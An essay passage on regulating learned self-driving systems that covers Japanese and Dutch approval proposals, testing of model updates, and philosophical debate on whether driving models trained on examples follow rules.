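Japan proposes to identify and discuss the issues, including whether such systems need their own requirements, before considering amendments. This order is sensible because a hasty demand that every decision be explained could lead companies to add a language model that produces plausible explanations unrelated to how the system steers.

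Later that month the Netherlands presented a different idea, an AI management system, in which regulators would examine how a company handles its data, develops and validates its models, controls changes and monitors vehicles in use. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one aim is to avoid repeat approvals for model updates. Companies would welcome that because they update often, but the school-bus fault came with an update. A lighter process would be easier to accept if every new model had to pass a fixed set of tests before it reached the fleet, covering hazards such as stop arms and children at the kerb, and the authority received the results.

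### What a learned driver may do better

If nobody can write down everything a good driver knows, it makes sense to let an automated vehicle learn from good drivers instead. Philosophical Disquisitions makes this point against Purves and colleagues, who assumed that a programmer must spell out the principles.

Learning to drive from examples resembles McDowell's account of how good people know what to do: they see a situation in a certain way rather than applying principles to it. An experienced driver sees that a man at the kerb is about to cross, but would struggle to list the cues, perhaps a shift of weight or a glance over the shoulder. A model trained on enough crossings may pick up the same cues, along with the small adjustments of speed that people use to settle who goes first. Rule-writers would find many of these hard even to name.

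Some generalists argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people could acquire moral skill only if morality had enough pattern in it to learn. People can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, even though grammar has rules. If that is right, a learned driving system has found rules, though perhaps far too many for anyone to write or read. Whether it has rules matters much more to a court that wants to know what the vehicle was following than to a pedestrian.

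A model that imitates people will also copy their habits at stop signs unless its trainers filter those out. Some particularists, who regard human wisdom as a wide-ranging skill, also accept that it can fail in utterly new circumstances. Learned driving is probably strongest in situations that are common and hard to describe, such as a merge in slow traffic. A school bus with its stop arm out is rarer in the recordings and very easy to describe, so a written rule is worth having as a check even if the model usually gets it right. A highway patrol car parked across a lane is both rare and hard to describe, and neither method offers much assurance in that case yet.
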